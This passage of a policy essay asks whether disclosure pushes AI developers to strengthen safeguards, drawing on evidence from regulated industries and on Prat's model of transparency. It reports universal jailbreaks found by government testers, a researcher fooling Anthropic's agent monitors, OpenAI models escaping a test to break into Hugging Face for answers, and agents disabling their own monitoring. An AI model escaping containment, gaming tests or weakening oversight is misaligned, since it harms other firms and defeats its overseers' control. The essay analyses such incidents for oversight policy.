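Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) examined this change in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* by comparing mines with SEC-registered owners to other mines. The lawyer Karen Woody summarised their working paper, which covers 151 registered owners, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity also fell, which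 suggests that the owners made real changes to how miners worked.

Investors probably drove the response. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value after disclosing an imminent-danger order, which an inspector issues when miners face immediate danger. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million, almost four times the largest fine for a single violation of California's SB 53. The study's main weakness is that SEC-registered companies differ from other mine owners. If they faced other pressure in the same years, such as closer attention from inspectors or the press, its effects would look like effects of disclosure.

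The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, took a harsher approach. From 2009 it sent local media and the trade press a press release about any employer it fined at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. A workplace fined $41,000 was probably not much more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but OSHA issued a press release only about the first.

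*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) relies on this cut-off, which created a nearly random difference in which employers OSHA publicised. After OSHA publicised an employer, other workplaces complied much better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Safety+Health describes these other workplaces as nearby ones in the same industry. Their own records hadn't appeared in the newspaper, and presumably their managers wanted to avoid that.

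Johnson's evidence suggests that these employers feared a costly reaction from their own workers. The effect might be smaller today, because unions have lost power and many local news outlets are struggling, according to an article from the American Economic Association.

Researchers can observe violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspects, so if a press release changes which workplaces are inspected, recorded violations can change even when safety doesn't. This is the main difficulty, and Johnson's *Online Appendix* deals with it formally. The fall in injuries makes it more plausible that workplaces really became safer.

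### Do AI developers face similar conditions?

These cases are probably more favourable to disclosure than most. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 review that found little evidence for disclosure policies in general. They also cite research finding that surgery report cards did net harm because hospitals became choosier about patients. Even the more successful schemes worked under quite different conditions.

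| | Restaurants | Drinking water | Mines | Workplaces | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | County inspectors | Utilities, under government rules | Government inspectors | Government inspectors | Mostly the developers |
| Who sets the standard | County | Federal government | Federal government | Federal government | Mostly the developers |
| Who is in danger | Diners | Households | Miners | Workers | Mostly outsiders |
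| Can customers protect themselves by switching? | Yes | Hardly | Not in danger | Not in danger | Only from some harms |
| Who probably drove the response | Customers | Utility staff | Investors | Workers | Unclear |

Disclosure could work on AI developers even though they run their own tests. Water utilities also ran their own tests, and they still seem to have improved. But the government told the utilities which contaminants to test for, the limit for each and when to take readings, whereas AI developers in the United States make most of the equivalent choices themselves.

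The biggest difference from AI is probably that all four industries already had enforceable safety rules. Los Angeles could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row, and OSHA could fine an employer with or without issuing a press release. Publishing violations gave companies another reason to follow the rules, and readers needed no expertise to understand that a violation was bad. No American law determines whether an AI developer's score of 3 in 100 is too high, so customers and journalists have to judge for themselves or rely on the developer's own threshold.

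Catastrophic harm from AI is also much harder to count. Water systems in the national study had about 64,000 health-based violations in 12 years. Food-borne illness hospitalized only 309 to 431 people in Los Angeles County each year, and one regional outbreak was enough to mislead researchers about the effect of the cards. Suppose ten AI developers each had a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and disclosure cut that to 1%. The expected number of catastrophes over a decade would fall from two to one. That would be a huge benefit, but nobody could distinguish it from luck. Researchers will have to look for effects on something more common, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards. Everyday harms, such as fraud committed with a chatbot's help, are easier to count but may not be a good guide to the rare ones.

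Customers can switch between AI models fairly easily, but they have less reason to do so than diners did. Someone who eats at a dirty restaurant risks getting ill, whereas the victims of a misused model will mostly be strangers to the company that bought it. Customers have more reason to switch when a model could harm them directly, such as by leaking their data.

Leslie himself warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that the restaurant results might not apply everywhere. His example was health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer. Some patients want the cheapest care and others want the best, so one grade can't mean the same thing to all of them. The insurers might also try to earn a good grade on criteria that don't suit them. Buyers of AI similarly differ in what they want.

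Investors are a more promising audience, and the mine study suggests that regulators could reach them easily by requiring safety results in financial reports, which shareholders already read. Google, Microsoft and Meta publish these reports, and Anthropic has filed to list its shares. But AI investors may not react as mine investors did. An order to protect miners from imminent danger is plainly bad news for the company, whereas some investors might welcome a high pre-mitigation score on a hacking or biology test because it also shows that the model is very capable.

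Restaurants and water utilities could fix many of their problems with familiar methods. In Los Angeles, restaurant hygiene scores had finished improving by the second quarter of 1998. AI developers can quickly add another filter or restrict access, but some safeguards that the next generation of models will need may not exist yet. Even a developer that badly wants a better evaluation result might have to wait for new research, or settle for a result that only looks better.

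Because there are so few frontier developers, each is likely to notice when a regulator publicly penalises a rival. OSHA's experience suggests that this could make the others more careful. But a developer that saw a rival penalised under SB 53 for breaking its framework could either improve its own safeguards or rewrite its own framework to promise less.

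## Have AI developers strengthened safeguards after results were disclosed?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both repaired safeguards after government testers bypassed them, in one case within a day. It is harder to show that disclosure caused the repairs, because an outside test also tells the developer about a flaw it may not have known it had, and a company might fix that flaw even if it did not care about its reputation. The career-concerns model is about the extra effort that comes from being watched, so the question in each case is whether the company would have made the same change if its own staff had found the flaw.

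### Repairs after government tests in 2025

In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

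The public learned of this only in September, so public opinion can't have hurried the fix, although OpenAI knew a government office had the result. Most software companies would also want to fix a serious flaw in a live product quickly, whoever found it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 to test its safeguards against biological misuse. AISI looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. OpenAI let AISI test unreleased safeguards and switch off parts of the system to examine the rest. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and after each round OpenAI strengthened the system and AISI attacked it again. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to correct how it enforced its rules or to retrain its filters.

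According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of similar tests on the filters that guard its Claude models. Anthropic patched several weaknesses and, after one universal jailbreak, redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The redesign is better evidence of real effort than a patch, since a company that only wanted a clean result could have blocked only that jailbreak. However, Anthropic gave no before-and-after figures.

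Both governments support these accounts but add little to them. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI welcomes the companies' posts and refers readers to them for details. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, does the same.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites these tests in arguing that transparency improves safety practices. The tests show that outsiders can find flaws a developer has missed. The paper also suggests that developers will behave better in order to look "best in class", and cites research in which employees improved their work when they expected an audit. Any such improvement would come from being watched, but the research wasn't about AI developers.

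### Are the safeguards harder to break?

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts broke the earlier system's biological safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the later system's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new method.

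At least some safeguards therefore improved a great deal, and an outside organisation measured the difference. AISI doesn't name the two systems, so readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or a careful company released its model after a careless one. AISI has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

More capable models don't seem to have stronger safeguards automatically. In a public contest, differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attack. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort and money a company puts into them. Disclosure can only work by changing a developer's decisions, and how much to invest in safeguards is one of them.

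Developers have put much more effort into safeguards against some dangers than others. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests (Davies, 2025). Developers might concentrate on biology because they publish biology results and outsiders read them, or equally because a biological weapon could kill a great many people. AISI adds that a category with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying honest customers.

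Protection against hacking has been harder to achieve. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

The card for the next model, GPT-5.6, shows that blocking reported jailbreaks may not make new ones much harder to find. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. It had more help than a criminal would, since it could see the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact rules. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

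OpenAI treated flaws found by its own systems in much the same way. Its automated search produced a jailbreak with which the model solved 10% of tasks on a hacking benchmark, despite the safeguards. After further work, the figure for that attack fell to zero. OpenAI also says it dealt with everything that four private testing firms had found before launch. The card gives no sign that outsiders' findings got better treatment, as one might expect if outside scrutiny were the main motive. This is only weak evidence against that motive, because OpenAI knew it would publish the internal result too.

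The same card also reports a result that got worse. On the most dangerous biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. In return, it wrongly refused far fewer harmless requests. The loss of protection may be small because OpenAI has other filters behind the model's own refusals. But OpenAI accepted the decline even though it had to show it to the public.

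### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes *risk reports*, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It showed unredacted drafts of a pilot report on sabotage by its models to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) reviewed the report in October 2025.

Anthropic produced another sabotage report on 11 February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic gave METR a revised version 20 days after the first, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match.

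METR was more critical of Anthropic's broader risk report from the same month. In one section, Anthropic argued that Claude automating research and development posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and its updated review, which covered the changes, reached the same conclusion.

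METR criticised Anthropic's argument, but the risk may still be as low as Anthropic believes. The expected response was a better document. A clearer explanation of why a company trusts a monitor helps readers judge the monitor, but does not change how well the monitor works.

METR's other work at Anthropic did lead to fixes. In early 2026, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside the company attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents for bad behaviour. According to METR (2026), he found several new weaknesses, none of which seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report, and Anthropic had patched some of them by late March. In a progress report that June, METR added that Rein had disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught Rein almost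 at once if they could have read his notes.

This is one of the better-documented cases because the outsider who found the flaws also vouches for some of the fixes, but the evidence covers only part of the safeguard. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's own figures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which staff read about 50. Other AI systems filter the rest, so a patched monitor may correctly flag a record that no person reads.

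### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic also changed what it must do after a bad result. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed it to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment and gave published risk reports a larger role.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and those who had stopped would lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when rivals keep going, and that Anthropic dropped it just when it might have begun to matter. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a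 safe AI company" and cited this decision.

The change has some advantages, even for disclosure. A company that must stop work after a bad result has a strong reason not to look for one. If it only has to publish and explain the result, its staff can be more candid. But the old policy specified what the company should do when its safeguards were inadequate, while the new one depends much more on whether observers read the reports and put pressure on the company.

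Outside reviewers have so far had limited means of getting developers to strengthen safeguards. METR could say in May that a central argument was inadequate, but it couldn't require a stronger safeguard. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can ask for an outside review, but the commentator Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it hadn't done so for the August 2026 report. METR still published reviews of two sections of that report in October and November, according to its list of its work.

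### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

OpenAI made some of its most expensive changes after something had gone wrong. In July 2026 it disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their restrictions and reached the open internet. The television station KEYT reported that the models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the test answers. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described further incidents in which models being tested by two outside partners had gone beyond the limits of the test.

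Three days later, OpenAI paused internal work involving Astra, a new model, until it met stricter security standards. As of a later update, the work was still on hold while OpenAI moved it to better-protected systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of agents. Mia Glaese, its head of research, told reporters that these measures were meant to "prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again".

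Any sensible company would tighten its controls after its software broke into another firm, so some of these changes would surely have come without publicity. Publicity is more likely to have influenced the pause, because holding back a new model is costly. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, describes OpenAI doing so while Anthropic and Meta were disclosing incidents of their own and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Of the cases here, this one looks most like a response to observers, but it also involved the most alarming flaw, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two influences.

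Outsiders have partly checked the results. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that they couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. In October, staff from the same two organisations reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system during three weeks of attacks on it.

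OpenAI has continued to publish cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June, before the August changes. A few days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The monitoring was evidently still fallible after the expansion. The number of cases can't show whether it improved, because better monitoring catches more misbehaviour and so gives OpenAI more to disclose.

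### When the system card comes late

Google and xAI came under pressure in 2025 for publishing too little. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its system card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card, drew public criticism from safety researchers at rival companies, and published the card in August.

The criticism may have speeded up the paperwork. There is little sign that it produced safeguards as good as the best in the industry. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, to see what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). (AISI did break GPT-5.6's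 hacking safeguards, but with inside information that ordinary attackers don't have.)

The two companies that did well had also let government testers examine their safeguards closely for at least a year, while Google DeepMind and xAI joined CAISI's testing programme only in May 2026. Outside testing may explain the difference, but the same pattern could appear even if testing had no effect, because a company that already takes safeguards seriously is more likely both to pay for them and to invite testers in.

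### Grading the cases

The table separates changes to safeguards from changes to documents. The last column is a judgement about what the developer would have done if it had learned of the problem privately.

| Case | What changed | How fast | Who confirms the change | Likely without disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Safeguard | One business day | OpenAI; NIST in general terms | Yes |
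| AISI and OpenAI's biology safeguards, 2025 | Safeguard | Over about three months | OpenAI, which also reports AISI's view | Mostly |
| Both institutes and Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Safeguard, including a redesign | Over about a year | Anthropic; AISI in general terms | Patches yes, redesign uncertain |
| AISI and GPT-5.5 | Safeguard | Not stated | OpenAI only; AISI tried and couldn't | Probably |
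| AISI and GPT-5.6 | Safeguard, for specific flaws | By launch | OpenAI; AISI expects similar flaws | Probably |
| METR and Anthropic's monitoring, 2026 | Safeguard, in part | Within weeks | METR | Probably |
| METR and Anthropic's risk reports, 2026 | Document | Weeks to months | METR | Probably not |
| OpenAI after Hugging Face, 2026 | Safeguard, and a pause | Within weeks | OpenAI; outsiders found new flaws in the monitoring | Partly |
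| Google and xAI system cards, 2025 | Document | About three to six weeks | Anyone can read them | Uncertain |

Observers seem to have influenced documents most clearly, since a developer has little reason to revise them unless someone will read them. Developers have also repaired safeguards, but most of these repairs look like what a company would do on learning of a flaw, even without public disclosure. The list is also biased toward flaws that were fixed, because companies readily announce problems they have solved, while a flaw that a tester reported and the developer ignored would probably never appear in it.

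### What comparison would show a causal effect?

The main duties in California's SB 53 don't apply to smaller frontier developers, so the law might allow the kind of comparison that economists made for water utilities and mines. Researchers could have one institute attack the safeguards of developers with revenue above and below $500 million, before and after the law took effect in January 2026, and see whether the larger developers' safeguards improved more.

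Suppose experts needed 5 hours to break the average covered model before the law and 9 hours after it, while the time for uncovered models rose from 2 hours to 4. Covered models gained 4 hours and uncovered ones gained 2, so the law appears to have added 2 hours. But covered models became 1.8 times as hard to break and uncovered ones twice as hard, so in proportional terms the law appears to have had a slightly negative effect. If there were hundreds of companies, researchers could check which comparison fitted the trend before the law. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the large ones differ from the small ones in money and model capability. They also faced new European enforcement and the fallout from the Hugging Face incident in the same year.

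A testing institute could get a clearer answer with an experiment. It might find 20 flaws in a developer's safeguards and report them all privately to the developer. It would then choose 10 at random and announce that it would publish a general description of them after 60 days. The developer would already know about all 20, so if it fixed those 10 sooner than the others, publicity must have been the reason.

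The institute would still need to check whether the company was shifting effort from unpublicised flaws to publicised ones. Suppose every flaw would have taken 20 days to fix without publicity, and the company now fixes the publicised half in 15 days and the other half in 25. Publicity appears to save 10 days, but the average is still 20 and users are no safer. The institute could detect this by also measuring fix times for a group of flaws from a period when it planned to publish nothing.

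A US request to delay British testing of new AI models may have created a natural experiment. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US officials had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). It had reportedly reversed that request by mid-October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). If models released in between were easier to break than those released just before and after, the lack of British testing would be a plausible reason. However, the gap lasted only a few weeks, and US officials still planned to test the models. The gap was also not entirely imposed from outside, since Anthropic had reportedly already declined to submit another model to AISI within the previous month (Kelly, 2026).

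## Can seeing a developer's decisions make those decisions worse?

A developer can work hard on its safeguards and still choose the wrong ones. It might install a biology filter because its rivals have one, although its engineers would rather monitor accounts closely. Readers of its system card expect a competent company to have a filter, so if the developer follows its engineers instead and something goes wrong, it will look incompetent.

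Economists call this a *delegated decision*, because the people affected by it leave the choice to someone better informed, the agent. Holmström's model covers only how hard an agent works. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studied how being watched affects an agent's judgement, and found that people are sometimes better off not seeing what their agent decided.

Prat distinguishes seeing an agent's *action* (what the agent decided) from seeing its *consequence* (how the decision turned out). An investor who learns that a fund returned 7% sees the consequence. If the fund also sends a list of the shares it bought, the investor sees the action too.

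### Prat's example, step by step

An expert chooses 0 or 1 on behalf of a client. The world is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and the right choice matches the state. The expert is equally likely to be good or bad, and nobody, including the expert, knows which. Before choosing, the expert gets a private signal of 0 or 1 about the state. The client later forms an opinion of the expert's ability, and the expert cares only about that opinion.

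A bad expert's signal is no better than a coin toss. A good expert's signal is always right in state 1 but no better than a coin toss in state 0, so skill helps only when the state is 1.

Good experts therefore receive a 1 three-quarters of the time, and bad experts half the time. If the client could read the signal, a 1 would raise the probability that the expert is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and a 0 would lower it to 1/3. Prat calls the 1 the "smart" signal. A 0 is still worth following, because it makes state 0 twice as likely as state 1.

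Suppose the client sees only whether the choice was right. If experts follow their signals, good ones are right 3/4 of the time and bad ones 1/2, so a success raises the client's belief that the expert is good to 3/5 and a failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat gives 2/5 for a failure, but this error doesn't affect the argument.) Experts therefore protect their reputations by following the signal, which makes them right as often as possible. The decision is then right 5/8 of the time.

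Now suppose the client sees the action as well, and expects experts to follow their signals. From the action and the outcome the client can work out the state, and then believes that the expert is good with these probabilities:

| | State was 1 | State was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chose 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Expert chose 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

An expert who chose 0 in state 1 must be bad, because a good expert never makes that mistake. In state 0, good and bad experts are both guessing, so the client learns nothing about the expert from the choice. Choosing 1 is therefore at least as good for the expert's reputation in either state. An expert with a signal of 0 can expect the client's belief that the expert is good to average 1/3 after choosing 0, and 5/9 after choosing 1 against the evidence.

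Experts whose signal is 0 therefore start choosing 1, and the client can no longer rely on the choice to reflect the signal. Prat proves that this example has no stable outcome in which experts' choices reflect their signals. All experts choose the same way whatever their signals, they are right only half the time, and the client learns nothing about which experts are good.

This happens because skill helps so much more in one state than in the other. If a good expert's error rate in state 0 were 1/4 or less, instead of 1/2, experts would follow their signals even with the client watching. The client should then observe the expert's action, because doing so gives extra information about ability without changing the decision.

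Prat shows that the cases in which a client would do better to promise not to look at an expert's decision are also those in which the client would learn most by looking once the expert has chosen. This makes the promise hard to keep. A regulator that had agreed not to look at a developer's decisions would probably want to see them after an accident, and the developer would know that in advance.

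### Translating the example to AI

Prat had fund managers, company executives and politicians in mind, so applying his model to AI developers is an interpretation. In this interpretation, the developer is the expert and observers are the client. The state is how dangerous the AI model is, and the signal is what the developer's own tests and staff have found. The action is the risk level and safeguards that the developer announces, and the consequence is whether these matched the actual danger.

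On this reading, developers whose announcements attract close attention will announce what people expect of a competent developer, even when their own findings contradict it.

Conformity could make developers either too cautious or not cautious enough. If finding a hidden danger takes skill, while any team can fail to find one, then reporting danger makes a developer look skilled. Developers will tend to declare a high risk and add the usual heavy safeguards, even when their own tests suggest that the model is harmless. But if observers think the hard part is establishing that a powerful model is safe to release, then a confident finding of low risk makes a developer look skilled, and developers will be tempted to announce one despite worrying results.

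Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, describe several versions of this problem in government. Officials do what people expect a good official to do, which may not be what serves the public best. They sometimes choose the popular policy, but they may also take a bold risk to look capable when the conventional choice would probably be better. A developer might similarly announce an ambitious new safeguard when an ordinary filter would work better. Officials may also stick to a policy after the evidence has turned against it. A developer might likewise keep a published threshold after its tests show the threshold is too high, because changing it would look like admitting a mistake.

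### When observers rarely learn who was right

Experts who ignore their signals are wrong more often, but this hurts them only if the client finds out. Prat proves that the more often clients see consequences, the more often they can see actions without leading experts to ignore their signals.

His example can be extended to show how strict the limit is. Suppose the client sees the consequence with one probability and the action, independently, with another. Using the beliefs above, experts will follow their signals only if the client sees the action no more often than this:

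| Chance that the client sees the consequence | Highest chance of seeing the action that keeps experts honest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.3% |

These percentages apply only to the example, but system cards do seem close to the worst combination. Everyone can read the announced safeguards on release day, while catastrophes are so rare that observers may never learn whether the safeguards suited the hazard. If no attack follows, strong protection may have worked or been unnecessary, and a developer that added weak protection looks equally competent.

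Political economists have studied a similar problem called *pandering*, in which politicians choose a policy that voters think is good for them while knowing that another would be better. Snyder (2011), writing about research by Kenneth Shotts of Stanford and his colleagues, gives the example of California governor Earl Warren. In 1950, during a difficult re-election campaign, Warren proposed a loyalty oath for all state employees, seven months after denouncing one for university staff. His later writings show that he knew the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

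In one of these models, voters re-elect a politician who made the popular choice unless they learn it was wrong, but re-elect one who made the unpopular choice only if they learn it was right. Suppose the popular choice has a 20% chance of being right, and voters have a 10% chance of learning which choice was right before the election. A politician who makes the popular choice has an 8% chance of being voted out, because it must be wrong and voters must find out, so they have a 92% chance of re-election. A politician who makes the unpopular choice has an 8% chance of re-election. If voters always found out in time, the chance of re-election would be 20% after the popular choice and 80% after the unpopular one.

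Outside commentary usually reduces pandering by politicians, but commentators make mistakes. A politician may avoid a good but unpopular policy for fear that the press will wrongly attack it. Commentators who criticise only when the evidence is overwhelming can therefore leave politicians freer to do what they think is right. Experts who review system cards might influence developers in the same way. If they treat every unfamiliar safeguard as a warning sign, developers will stick to familiar ones.

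Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, calculate how often the public must learn the truth for officials to stop pandering. In their model, officials know which of two actions is better for the public, but voters know only which is more likely to be better. Some officials share the public's interests and others don't. All want to make the choice they prefer and to stay in office.

Suppose staying in office is worth twice as much to officials as making that choice. If voters never learn in time who was right, every official chooses the popular action, and voters learn nothing from the election about which officials to trust. This complete pandering can persist until voters have at least a one-in-four chance of finding out in time. Once the chance is above one-half, even officials who don't share the public's interests choose the right action, because they expect voters to catch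 them otherwise.

Pandering also removes the reason to investigate, because an official who will make the popular choice anyway gains nothing by finding out which choice is better. Similarly, a developer that will install the standard filter regardless may see little point in an expensive test of the alternatives.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that the case for officials who don't face re-election, such as judges, is strongest when the public knows little about the issue, good information is expensive and feedback is slow. AI safety meets all three conditions. But unlike a judge, a developer sells the product it is making decisions about.

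### When seeing consequences also does harm

In Prat's model, seeing the consequences of a decision can only help. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that this result depends on the assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

Suppose a developer's tests leave a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Society loses 100 if the developer omits a safeguard that turns out to be necessary, and 1 if it adds an unnecessary one. The average loss is then 10 without the safeguard and 0.9 with it, so society wants the safeguard. But a developer that wants events to prove it right has reason to omit the safeguard, because that decision will turn out right nine times out of ten. Making consequences easier to see strengthens this temptation.

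Observers could try to punish missed dangers more than false alarms. This is difficult if they use the outcome to judge the developer's skill, because a correct forecast is evidence of skill whatever the stakes.

Fox and Van Weelden also find that when one state of the world is much more likely than the other beforehand, it is never best to see both the action and the consequence. This could well apply to AI, since catastrophic misuse of any particular model is presumably unlikely. In that case, better information about outcomes wouldn't make it safe to publish decisions too, contrary to what Prat's complementarity might suggest.

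### Do people really behave like this?

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested related predictions in a laboratory. Two committee members each received private information about which of two options was right. Able members knew the answer, while the others had a clue that was more likely right than wrong. They could talk before voting, and the status quo changed only if both voted to change it. Members earned more if an observer thought they were able.

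When the observer sees only the committee's decision, members can be expected to share what they know and admit when they are unsure. When the observer also sees the discussion and the votes, members should be unwilling to admit that their evidence is inconclusive. They should also refuse to change their minds after the discussion, because an able member would never need to.

Suppose half of all members are able and the rest have clues that are right 60% of the time. According to Fehrler and Hughes's formulas, a secret committee makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, and a public one 20% of the time on average. The public committee is wrong 36% of the time when change is right but only 4% when the status quo is right, because two stubborn members rarely agree on a change.

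In the laboratory, public committees made more wrong decisions than secret ones, although people were more truthful in public than the theory predicted. Fehrler and Hughes had expected no harm from publishing the votes while keeping the discussion private, but committees under this rule made about as many mistakes as fully public ones.

The lopsided mistakes could be an advantage for a developer's release committee if every member has to approve a release, because publicity then makes it harder to approve a dangerous model, though it also holds back some safe ones. But if stopping a release requires every member to agree, publicity makes it harder to stop a dangerous one.

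Fehrler and Hughes also cite some evidence from outside the laboratory. An analysis of transcripts from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee found that transparency made discussions more scripted. Younger members, who had more of their careers ahead of them, began to speak more like the chairman. But other researchers have used the same meeting record to support different models, so it isn't clear why members changed their behaviour.

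Fund management offers a weaker test. In an earlier draft of *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2004) imagines a manager choosing between shares in large, established companies and small technology firms. If knowing when to buy technology shares depends more on skill, buying them makes the manager look skilled. A manager whose client can see the portfolio may therefore buy them even when the established companies look more promising. American research from 1992 found that pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although pension clients monitor their managers more closely and discuss strategy with them directly. This fits Prat's prediction, but the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways that affect returns.

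Nobody has shown that an AI developer ignored its own findings in order to look conventional, but such a case would be hard to detect because the findings are usually private. If developers were conforming strongly, their safeguards should be similar, yet FAR.AI's comparison found large differences between companies. That doesn't refute Prat's model, because it assumes the client sees what the expert does, whereas readers of a system card see only what the developer says it has done. Developers' announcements could therefore converge while their safeguards remain very different.

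OpenAI's pause on internal work with Astra in August 2026 looks like a decision based on its own evidence, since stopping work on a new model is unconventional. The pause came after the Hugging Face break-in had become public, when observers could see a consequence as well as an action. Prat's model implies that a developer has more reason to follow its own evidence when observers can see both, though a single case can't confirm this.

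### Would it help to hide the decisions?

Even if publishing developers' decisions leads them to conform, keeping those decisions private may protect the public less. Suppose the standard safeguard is the right one 80% of the time, and there is a 60% chance that a developer's interests match the public's. In Maskin and Tirole's model, a developer free to follow its own judgement would choose correctly only 60% of the time, because they assume that an agent with other interests always chooses wrongly. That assumption is extreme, but developers do earn money by releasing models early, so their interests can differ from the public's.

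Conventions work less well when the technology changes. The standard safeguard might be right for 80% of last year's models but only half of next year's. The first developer to notice this would have the most useful private information, but also the strongest reputational reason to ignore it.

Hiding decisions would also remove other checks. The client in Prat's model can use what they see only to judge the expert, but people who know about a developer's safeguards can act on what they learn. Testers can attack a safeguard and report its flaws, as CAISI and AISI have done, and a hospital can refuse to use a badly protected model. In Prat's example, decisions are right 1/2 of the time when visible and 5/8 of the time when hidden. If outsiders could correct one in four of the wrong decisions they saw, visible decisions would also be right 5/8 of the time.

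Developers may also be unable to keep their deliberations secret. In Fehrler's model of committees, the threat of leaks cancels the benefits of secrecy. A committee that fears leaks approves projects as often as a formally public one, and the people it serves are no better off. Laboratory results supported this. AI developers have thousands of employees, some of whom disagree strongly with their company's safety decisions, so a developer would be unwise to assume its deliberations will stay private.

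Another approach is to change who gathers the evidence. Patacconi and Vikander (2013), in *On the (Mis-)Use of Information for Public Debate*, model a government that needs public support for a policy, such as going to war, that it wants more than the public does. The government can influence the agency that reports on whether the policy is wise. If the report will be published, the government is tempted to slant it. Secrecy removes the temptation but is never best for the public, because an independent agency can supply unbiased evidence that the government still has to publish. An independent agency isn't always best for the public either. A government that knows its evidence is slanted towards the policy is more reluctant to act on it, which can benefit a public that is less keen on the policy.

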